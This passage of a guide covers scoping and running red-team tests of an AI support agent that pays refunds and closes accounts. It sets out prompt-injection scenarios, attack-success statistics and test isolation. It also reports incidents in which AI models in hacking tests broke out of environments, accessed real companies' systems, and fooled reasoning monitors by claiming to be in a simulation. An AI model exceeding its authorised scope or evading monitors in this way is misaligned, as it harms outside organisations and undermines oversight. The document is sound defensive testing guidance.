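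3. **Name the worst outcomes.** Describe each as something that happens to money, data or people. "A supplier's bank details change" is an outcome, while "prompt injection" is only a method.
4. **Choose the attacker positions.** Ask who can get text in front of the agent and what each of them would want.
5. **Set what is in and out.** Include every system on a path to a worst outcome, and exclude real people's data and companies that have not agreed to the test.
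6. **Define success as an action.** Count what the receiving systems did, whatever the agent wrote.
7. **Set the stop conditions.** State which events halt the test and who can restart it.

In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's researchers chose tests for a research assistant in a similar way. They considered what the assistant was for, what it could do, where an attack could enter and what the worst outcome would be. They note that an agent that cannot call tools needs no tests of tool misuse. They also match attacks to motives. Users have no reason to steal their own data, so a test of data theft should put the attack in a planted document instead of the user's request.

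By the same reasoning, the support agent's attackers have different goals. A customer may well lie about a parcel but has no reason to steal their own address. A stranger who has no order to lie about might instead want the whole customer list.

Success needs a strict definition because common testing tools measure text. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) discusses PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework for automated red-teaming, which can send large sets of hostile prompts and calculate how often the model refuses. If an agent replies that it will disable the firewall, PyRIT can score that sentence, but it cannot by itself detect whether the agent changed the firewall. The alliance recommends recording the agent's tool calls and comparing them with its replies.

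Each attempt against the support agent has three possible results: the agent proposes no harmful call, it proposes one that the receiving system refuses, or it proposes one that the receiving system carries out. Only the third is a success for the attacker, but testers should record refused calls too. Suppose a stranger's email makes the agent request a $900 refund, and the payment system refuses because the amount is over its limit. The email still manipulated the agent, so the same attack could succeed if the retailer later raised the limit to $1,000.

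The order of the steps also matters. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to OWASP's newer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, which was open for public comment in July 2026, describes eight phases, with planning and scoping first and system mapping third. This order suits outside testers, who need permission before they look at anything. But a company that sets the boundaries before mapping its systems may exclude the one that matters most. It can avoid this by giving a short first authorisation for mapping only, then setting the full scope.

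### The support agent's scope

Suppose the retailer has given the refund tool its own payment login with the $2,000 daily cap and changed nothing else, so the bookkeeping agent still acts on the support agent's emails.

| Entry | What the retailer and the testers agree |
|---|---|
| System under test | The support agent in a duplicate of the live system, with the same model version, system prompt, tools and limits |
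| Permissions | Read support mail, look up any account, refund up to $200 at a time and $2,000 a day, email any address |
| Reach through others | The bookkeeping agent, and through it supplier payments and suppliers' bank details |
| Worst outcomes | A stranger receives customers' data. A supplier's bank details change. The agent pays false claims up to the cap every day. |
| Attacker positions | A stranger who knows the support address, a customer with a genuine order, and a courier whose delivery notes appear in order records |
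| Allowed methods | Emails, attachments and delivery notes, in one message or several, including text meant to persist in the agent's stored notes |
| Systems in scope | Duplicates of the mail server, customer database, payment system and bookkeeping agent, filled with invented customers and suppliers |
| Excluded | All live systems, real customers and suppliers, the model provider's own systems, and direct contact with employees |
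| Autonomy settings | No approvals, as in live use, then a repeat with an employee approving refunds to a new card |
| Stop conditions | A message leaves the duplicate, real personal data appears, a working live credential turns up, or the switch that disables the agent fails |
| Restart | Only the retailer's head of security can restart the test, in writing |
| Records | Every tool call and every receiving system's log, encrypted, with access for named testers only |
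| Dates and signatures | Two weeks, signed by the leader of the test team and a senior manager at the retailer |

The scope also needs an exact list of findings. Any of these would count:

- an email that sends one customer's data to anyone else
- a supplier payment, or a change to a supplier's bank details, that began with an outsider's text
- a refund that contradicts the retailer's own records, such as one for a parcel the customer signed for
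- refunds above $200 each or $2,000 in a day, which would mean that the payment system's limits had failed

A refund given for a convincing lie is harder to classify. If the courier's records are blank and the customer insists that nothing arrived, a human employee would probably issue the refund too. Testers should count these refunds separately because they reflect how generous the refund policy is more than a weakness in the agent. A reply that promises a refund the agent never issues isn't a finding here either, but the retailer may want to log it because the customer could hold the retailer to the promise.

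Three attacker positions and three worst outcomes give nine scenarios. The retailer could drop the one in which the courier wants a refund, since the money would go to somebody else, and keep eight. Ghosh and colleagues ran each of their scenarios 105 times, and at that rate the support agent's test would take 840 runs. That is practical for software that answers an email in about a minute. Testing every tool against all twelve categories in the Cloud Security Alliance's guide would be much less practical.

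### When the agent can also close accounts

Customers often ask the retailer to close their accounts, so a developer gives the agent a tool for it. The scope changes in more places than the list of tools:

| Entry | What the retailer adds |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Closing any account, plus anything else that the tool's database login can change |
| Worst outcomes | The agent closes hundreds of accounts, or closes one at the request of somebody other than its owner |
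| Attacker positions | A person with a grudge against a customer, who knows the customer's email address |
| Findings | Any closure that the account's verified owner did not request |
| Autonomy settings | A repeat with an employee approving each closure |
| Recovery | Restoring the closed accounts from backup, with a record of how long it takes and what is missing |

Attackers with a grudge are easy to overlook. A customer's former partner has little use for an agent that can only pay refunds to the customer, but can do real damage with one that can delete the customer's order history. Each new permission can attract a different attacker, so the retailer has to ask again who would want to misuse the agent, and for what.

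The testers also need to check how the tool logs in. Until now, the agent's database login needed only read access. If the developer gives that same login write access, the lookup tool still can't request a change, but any tool that later shares the login might be able to. A separate login that can only mark accounts as closed would keep the added access small. The $2,000 cap doesn't limit closures, so the retailer also needs a daily limit on those, and the testers should try to exceed it.

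Testers also need to rerun the old scenarios, because the agent can combine the new tool with its old ones. Four tools allow 4¹⁰, or about 1.05 million, possible sequences of ten calls, and a fifth raises that to the 9.8 million calculated earlier. In one of the new sequences, the agent might refund a false claim and then close the account, removing the order history that would have exposed the fraud. Testing refunds and closures separately would miss this.

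Raising the refund limit from $200 to $300 would need far less work. The attackers and worst outcomes stay the same, and only a number in the list of findings changes. The refused calls from the first test already show how often the agent tried to refund more than $200.

### Two tests of whole sequences

Testing refunds and closures together means testing whole runs, as two studies have done. To test TrajRed, the attack method described earlier, Zhu and Yang used the four simulated workplaces in AgentDojo and paired each ordinary task with an attacker's goal. The attacker could do nothing except plant text in one place. They attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, training the attack generator on some pairs and reporting results on 141 others.

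TrajRed's progress score for a run is

progress = M / K,

where K is the number of calls in the known harmful sequence and M is how many of them the agent completed in order, starting from the first. Harmless calls in between don't affect the score. In one Slack task, the attacker wanted the agent to copy every channel's messages to an outside website, which took six calls. A plain, hand-written attack failed, but the agent had listed the channels and read all four of them, so it scored 5/6.

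| Workplace | Test pairs | TrajRed success | Success of the strongest trained rival | TrajRed progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 16 | 77.1% | 58.3% | 81.9% |
| Travel | 14 | 44.0% | 38.1% | 45.6% |
| Banking | 29 | 29.3% | 28.2% | 40.6% |
| Email and calendar | 82 | 16.9% | 15.0% | 18.1% |
| Average of the four | 141 | 41.8% | 34.9% | 46.6% |

The headline average gives the 16 Slack pairs as much weight as the 82 email and calendar pairs. Weighting every pair equally gives success rates of about 29% for TrajRed and 25% for its rival, so TrajRed still leads, but by less than in the headline average. In banking, one hand-written template succeeded 31.0% of the time, beating both. A test team should therefore try simple, well-known attacks before training anything.

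Differences between workplaces matter more than those between methods when choosing a scope. TrajRed's success rate varied more than fourfold with the tools, the tasks and the attacker's goals, even though the model stayed the same. A result from one set of tools is a poor guide to another, so the retailer can't rely on its supplier's benchmark score for an agent that reads email and pays refunds.

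Zhu and Yang also varied the model. Attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against the smallest, which had 0.6 billion parameters, 41.8% of the time against a 4-billion-parameter model, and 18.7% of the time against a 14-billion-parameter model. The smallest model was safe mainly because it could do so little, completing only 10.2% of ordinary tasks. A scope therefore has to name the model version that will run in production. All of these models are far weaker than the ones companies now deploy, so the percentages don't apply to current deployments.

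The retailer can use the progress score in the support agent's test scope. Leaking an address takes two calls, a lookup of the victim's account and an email to the attacker, so an attack that produces only the lookup scores 1/2. But the score depends on the testers guessing the sequence of calls. If the agent leaks the address by another route, such as a note that it reads back in a later session, the attack could score zero even though the address has leaked. The retailer should avoid this error as Zhu and Yang do, by counting an attack as successful when the attacker's goal is complete, whatever path the agent took.

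Ghosh and colleagues studied NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, an agent that searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, reflects on the summary and writes a report, always in that order. They inserted attacks either into the user's request or directly into the search results, then measured the effect at three stages. They used 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each and ran every attack five times, which made 2,310 runs and 6,930 measurements. A language model assigned most of the scores, which ranged from 0 for no effect to 1 for full success. Its scores exactly matched human labels on 76.8% of a sample of 99.

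| Where the attack entered | Average risk score after the first summary | In the final report |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Search results | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Attacks planted in search results weakened as the research assistant revised its work, but a user's own harmful request did not. This weakening helps a research assistant because people receive only its final report. It doesn't help an agent that acts at every step. If the support agent follows a planted instruction to issue a refund on its second turn and recovers by its fourth, the refund has already gone out.

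At least one attack worked completely in 19 of the 22 scenarios, including some scenarios with very low average scores. The researchers repeated four scenarios with added instructions in the final stage telling the model not to include unrelated links or text. Average risk fell by about half, but at least one attack still worked in each of the four.

Inserting attacks directly into search results saves a lot of time, because the testers don't have to write a document that the search engine will choose. But the scores then depend on the assumption that the assistant has already found the attacker's document. This assumption is nearly always true for email sent to the support agent, which reads every message. It is less safe for a courier's delivery note, which the agent reads only when it opens the corresponding order.

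AI-Q follows fixed steps and its tools are read-only, so Ghosh and colleagues could not test tool misuse. Their study supports measuring at several points in a run, but it offers little evidence about an agent that chooses its own steps and spends money. Zhu and Yang's simulated agents chose their own steps and could send payments, so that study is the closer match for the retailer, despite its weaker models.

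### Reach that nobody knew about

A scope built from a list of permissions may be wrong because the list may be wrong. Before the PocketOS incident, nobody would have listed "delete the live database" for a coding agent in a test environment, but a token stored on a disk made it possible. The six agencies also warn that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, and that many current evaluations can miss critical problems because they only partly reproduce real conditions.

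Testing on a duplicate makes this worse. Even a duplicate carefully built from the official configuration won't contain the forgotten token, because nobody knew to copy it. The agent could pass the test and then find the token during live work.

To reduce the problem, the retailer should have someone map the live machines, with authorisation to look but not to act. That person should search for stored credentials and check the receiving system's settings to establish what each one can do. The testers can then put a harmless imitation of each credential into the duplicate and give the agent ordinary work in which some calls fail. In the experiments described earlier, temporary errors pushed several models towards more powerful tools. This test would show whether the support agent looks for another way in.

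Defining findings as outcomes also helps. The support agent's scope counts any change to a supplier's bank details triggered by an outsider's text, whether it came through the bookkeeping agent or by a route nobody had mapped. A scope that listed only "attacks on the refund tool" would exclude this more serious result. It also makes sense to leave perhaps two of the ten days for testers to explore without a scenario.

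Exploration will eventually conflict with the rules of engagement. If the agent reaches a system that the scope doesn't mention, the testers have no authority to continue, and the system may belong to another company. They should stop, report what the agent reached and wait for a written extension. The retailer should treat the unexpected access as a finding immediately, even if no attack has used it, because it had underestimated the worst harm the agent could do.

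Even after these steps, some of what the agent can reach will remain unknown. The day after the mapping ends, a supplier may widen what an old credential can do, or a colleague may connect a new agent to the support mailbox. The scope should therefore include the date of the map and a list of the places the testers searched, so that a later reader can tell which connections the test could not have covered.

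## Running the test safely and judging a clean result

The support agent's scope keeps every attack on a duplicate of the retailer's systems, so the test doesn't touch real customers or money. But the agent is dangerous because of what the live systems let it do, and the duplicate may not let it do the same things. Suppose the duplicate payment system came with standard logins, and the bookkeeping agent's login there cannot change suppliers' bank details. The worst attack in the scope would fail in the test but could still work on the live system. A duplicate that allows too much is less harmful. If it has no refund limit, the testers will report a $900 refund that the live system would have refused.

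Testing the live agent avoids both errors, but a successful attack does real damage. If a tester gets the agent to email a real customer's address, the retailer has disclosed the address, even though the recipient was working for the retailer.

### Where to run the attacks

| Environment | What matches live use | What the test can miss | Where it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with simulated tools | The model, its instructions and the harness | Whatever the receiving systems would accept or refuse | Agents that only read harmless material, and early tests of any agent |
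| Replica with real permission rules and dummy accounts | The permissions and the connections between systems as well | Forgotten credentials, and anything that changed after the copying | Most tests of agents that can spend, send, change or delete |
| Limited live test | Everything | Rare failures, because testers can afford only a few attempts | Final checks on small actions that the company can undo |

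A simulated refund tool is a few lines of code that return a confirmation for any request. Attacks against it take very few resources, so testers can try thousands of emails and find the ones that make the model produce a harmful call.

The support agent pays out money and sends email, so it needs the replica. The retailer should export the permission rules from the live systems instead of retyping them, because someone working from memory will reproduce the permissions people think the agent has. An agent with a command shell also needs its replica to be inside a sealed sandbox.

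Testers can avoid part of the dilemma by checking the permissions without the model. For example, a tester can use the agent's live login to request a $201 refund by hand, to a card that the retailer owns. If the system refuses, the tester knows that it enforces the $200 limit on that request. If the system pays, the retailer has found a serious fault without losing the money. Testers can then use the replica to see what the model tries, and the manual checks to see what the live systems accept. The scope excludes live systems, so these checks need separate authorisation.

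After that, a live test of the agent can be small. It might consist of twenty emails from an invented customer with an invented order, while an employee watches and the payment system temporarily limits refunds to $1. Attacks aimed at other customers' data should stay on the replica, because the live agent might pick a real customer by mistake.

Companies that test models' hacking skills face the same dilemma over internet access. Irregular, which runs security tests for AI developers, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled access is sometimes critical to a realistic test because real attackers use the internet. It published this account in August 2026, after several of its customers' models had entered the systems of real companies.

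### Tests that reached real companies

These tests measured capability by giving a model a hacking exercise, such as retrieving hidden information from an invented company's network. The testers had switched off safeguards that protect the released products. The incidents therefore don't show how often a deployed agent would do the same, but they do show how a test environment can fail.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. In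 its September assessment, Anthropic counted seven runs across the four incidents, all in environments that Irregular had built.

Several parts of the set-up had failed:

- The machines had live internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company knew.
- Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.
- The prompts did not specify which systems were in scope.
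- In one exercise, the invented company had the same name as a real website.
- Nobody was monitoring the runs closely enough to stop them, although each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

In the case Anthropic described in July as the most serious, four runs reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another incident, a model's code ran on 15 outside systems. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything.

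Other developers had the same problem with Irregular's tests. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google confirmed three breaches from May, again in an environment that was meant to be offline. Google said that the model stopped in all three cases and that the company saw no need to disclose them publicly because the model did no damage. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that one of its models had also attacked a real website with the same name as the invented target.

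The total number of incidents is unclear. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular did not specify it. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different one.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a different kind of failure. The institute, which tests AI models for the British government, had deliberately given models internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. UK AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Its staff discovered the activity three days after it began, through a general security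 alert about unusual network traffic.

### Why instructions can't hold the boundary

The network and the accounts have to enforce the boundary of a test, just as the payment system, rather than a refund policy in the prompt, enforces the support agent's $200 limit. In the Irregular tests, the connection was left open despite a statement that there was no internet. In UK AISI's test, according to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but it didn't explain how the models could use the internet, and some of them used it to go outside the test.

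Better instructions would probably have helped. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often. But in a simulated repeat of another incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Besides using instructions to make a breach less likely, testers can use a closed network to limit what any model can reach.

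Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they dismissed evidence that their targets were real and pursued the task recklessly. It still believes none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned.

Isolation can fail too. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the configuration errors from the Hugging Face case, in which an OpenAI agent got out through a previously unknown flaw. A test environment therefore needs more than one layer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of outside testers:

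- By default, the environment has no outside connection except to the model, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- The keys for using the model stay outside the environment.
- Before the real runs, the model tries to escape under close supervision.
- Testers confirm that the task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline.
- The prompt states the scope as an order ("You should not access the internet") and makes no claim about what is possible.
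- A monitor that has the scope watches the run and ends it if the model goes outside.

Monitors shouldn't rely on the model's own explanation of its actions. Anthropic found that one set of its monitors, which read the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claims to be in a simulation as true. Such claims are less likely to mislead a monitor that checks network traffic. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

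For the support agent, the retailer can block every outgoing connection from the replica except the one to the model. The replica's logins should not work on any live system, and the invented customers' email addresses can use an ending such as ".example", which nobody can register. Before each day's attacks, a tester should try to reach an outside website and the live payment system from inside the replica, and both attempts have to fail.

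A support agent answering customers has much less reason to break out than a model in a hacking exercise. But if the testers use a second AI agent to write the attack emails, that agent needs stricter containment than the support agent because it has instructions to attack.

### What 300 clean tries prove

Suppose the boundary holds and the testers make 300 attempts without one success. If every attempt has the same chance p of working, independently of the others, the probability of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

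p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

If the true success rate were above 1%, a clean result would therefore occur less than one time in twenty. This is what it means to say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. For a large number of tries n, this upper limit is close to 3/n.

At a success rate of 1%, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The true rate may well be zero, but the test can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails 1% of the time.

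| Clean tries | Highest plausible success rate per try | Highest plausible chance for an attacker with 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 99.9% |
| 105 | 2.8% | 94% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 840 | 0.36% | 30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |

The support agent's test has 840 runs, 105 for each of eight scenarios. If all 840 are clean, the 0.36% limit on the attacker's success rate per try applies to an attacker who picks a scenario at random. For an attacker who always uses the weakest scenario, the limit is 2.8%, because only 105 runs tested it.

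The attempts also have to be independent. If the testers write 60 emails and send each one five times, they have made 300 attempts. But if an email that fails once nearly always fails again, those 300 attempts give little more evidence than 60 would, and the true success rate could still be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence.

Published work often reports clean results from small tests. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) rebuilt several well-known attack techniques as fixed templates and recorded no successes in 40 attempts on leading models. This is good evidence that those templates no longer work, but it is a weak measure of the models' resistance, since even 40 independent attempts could not rule out a success rate of up to 7.2%.

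Almost any test of this size will miss very rare failures. Irregular says that the incidents in its environments occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, 300 runs would have a 97% chance of containing no incidents.

The number of clean tries needed depends on the harm an attack could do. The $2,000 daily cap limits the loss from fraudulent refunds, so the retailer might accept 300 clean tries for that scenario. For a change to a supplier's bank details, it might want an attacker with 100 tries to have at most a 5% chance of succeeding, which would take about 5,800 clean tries to show. Making the bookkeeping agent ignore requests from the support address would take less work and give a stronger guarantee.

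### Attackers who adapt

The calculation assumes that the attacker's hundredth try is no better than the first. Real attackers read the agent's replies, drop what failed and build on what nearly worked. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success on each of the first 50 tries, then learns enough to raise it to 5% for the next 50. The chance of at least one success is then 95%, compared with 63% if all 100 tries had a 1% chance.

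In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the effect of tailoring attacks to a model. CAISI's *Technical Blog* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for that model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time on held-out tasks. The model is long out of date, but the experiment shows how misleading a low score can be when it comes from attacks the developer already knew about.

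CAISI also repeated attacks on five harmful tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. The average of only 80% suggests that attacks succeeded easily on some tasks but kept failing on others, so testers should report each outcome separately. Otherwise, readers could miss that an agent always refuses to leak data but can nearly always be talked into a refund.

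Defences can look strong for the same reason. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) tested published defences with attacks designed to get around them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) cite it in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* as evidence that adaptive attacks easily bypass defences that had reported a 0% attack success rate. *The Attacker Moves Second* also included a contest for human attackers, which paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge. Competitors could take the prize from each other by finding a shorter prompt, so they had a reason to keep improving attacks that already worked.

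### What large competitions found

Public competitions let hundreds of people attack the same agents, so they come closer than most tests to the pressure of real attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger of two recent competitions. Dziemian and colleagues reported the other in March 2026.

| | Zou and colleagues, 2025 | Dziemian and colleagues, 2026 |
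|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes divided by attempts | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The competitions used different models and tasks, and most attacks in the later one also had to leave no sign in the agent's final reply, so the similar shares don't mean that agents had stopped improving.

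In the 2025 competition, indirect injection succeeded far more often than direct injection, at 27.1% compared with 5.7% by the paper's own measure, which gives higher rates than the division in the table. When the researchers reran a selected set of attacks, they produced nearly every targeted behaviour within ten tries on most models. Those attacks had already succeeded before, so the result overstates what a newcomer would achieve, but attackers do share what works.

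In the later competition, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of working attacks. If the rate stayed at 0.5%, an attacker with 100 tries would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that more capable models were not consistently more resistant, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the hardest to fool.

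Opus 4.5's results also show how easily a narrow test can come out clean. Participants made the model carry out 13 of 37 harmful behaviours, so a company that had tested only some of the other 24 would have reported no successes. The roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 averaged about 324 per behaviour, although participants did not spread them evenly. For a typical behaviour that no participant triggered, the evidence is therefore about as strong as the 300 clean tries above, even with so many attackers.

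These rates don't carry over directly to the support agent. Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which tool call they needed. But they could send only one message, while someone writing to a support address can follow up. The models are also older than the ones companies now deploy.

The competition's attacks may be more useful to the retailer than its percentages. The 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked on every other model in the competition 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that beat only weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Testers with a small budget should so start with attacks that have worked on a resistant model. They should also record any attack that succeeds once and then fails, because many successful attacks did not work reliably when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

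Attack success rates vary similarly between tasks in automated contests. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a baseline attacker made 50 attempts at each of 21 scenarios against agents running one small open-weight model. The attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and never succeeded in three others.

### Checking that the test could have failed

A clean result may only mean that the test was broken. The attack emails might have landed in a spam folder, or the refund log might have been turned off. To rule this out, the testers can run the same attacks on a weakened copy of the agent, for example one with an easily fooled model and no refund limit. If nothing succeeds there either, the clean result doesn't show that the agent is safe.

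*ACEA* (2026), an automated contest between attacking and defending models, includes a check that its scoring can detect a successful attack. The scoring recorded 21 successes in 30 rounds against a permissive target model with the weakest defence. The same attacker never succeeded against another target model with the same defence.

The retailer's report should therefore give the number of tries for each scenario, the number of distinct attacks among them, whether the attackers could adapt, and the result on the weakened copy. A manager can learn much more from "No successes in 105 tries, using 40 different emails, with two testers revising them after each reply" than from "passed".

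### Changes that void a result

A test result applies to the agent that the testers attacked. Four kinds of change make it out of date:

| Change | What the old result no longer covers | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | Sequences that combine it with the old tools | Every scenario, plus new ones for the tool |
| A new permission | The worst outcomes, and perhaps who would want to attack | The manual check on the live system, then every scenario that can reach the permission |
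| A new model or model version | How often any attack works | Everything, with some attacks written for the new model |
| A new approval rule | What happens between a harmful proposal and the action | The scenarios that the rule affects, with people reviewing at a realistic pace |

*ACEA* shows why a new model voids so much of an earlier test, since changing only the target model moved the attacker's success rate from zero to 70%. A model that is safer on average could still be weaker against a particular attack. The retailer should lock the model version in its contract or settings where it can, because otherwise a supplier's automatic update would invalidate the test without anyone at the retailer deciding to change the model.

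New agent software also calls for a retest, even if the model stays the same. *OpenART* (2026) attacked 15 agents, each on five models, and found that the agent's implementation was strongly associated with safety after accounting for the model and how well the agent did ordinary work.

Removing a permission is usually safe, but a short rerun of the test is still worth doing because the agent will now be refused where its calls used to succeed, and it may respond by trying a more powerful tool.

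Results also go out of date when the retailer changes nothing, because attackers keep finding new techniques. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition every quarter for this reason. The retailer could give each result an expiry date, as Zeltser's matrix does for grants of autonomy, and rerun the scenarios with recent attacks before that date.
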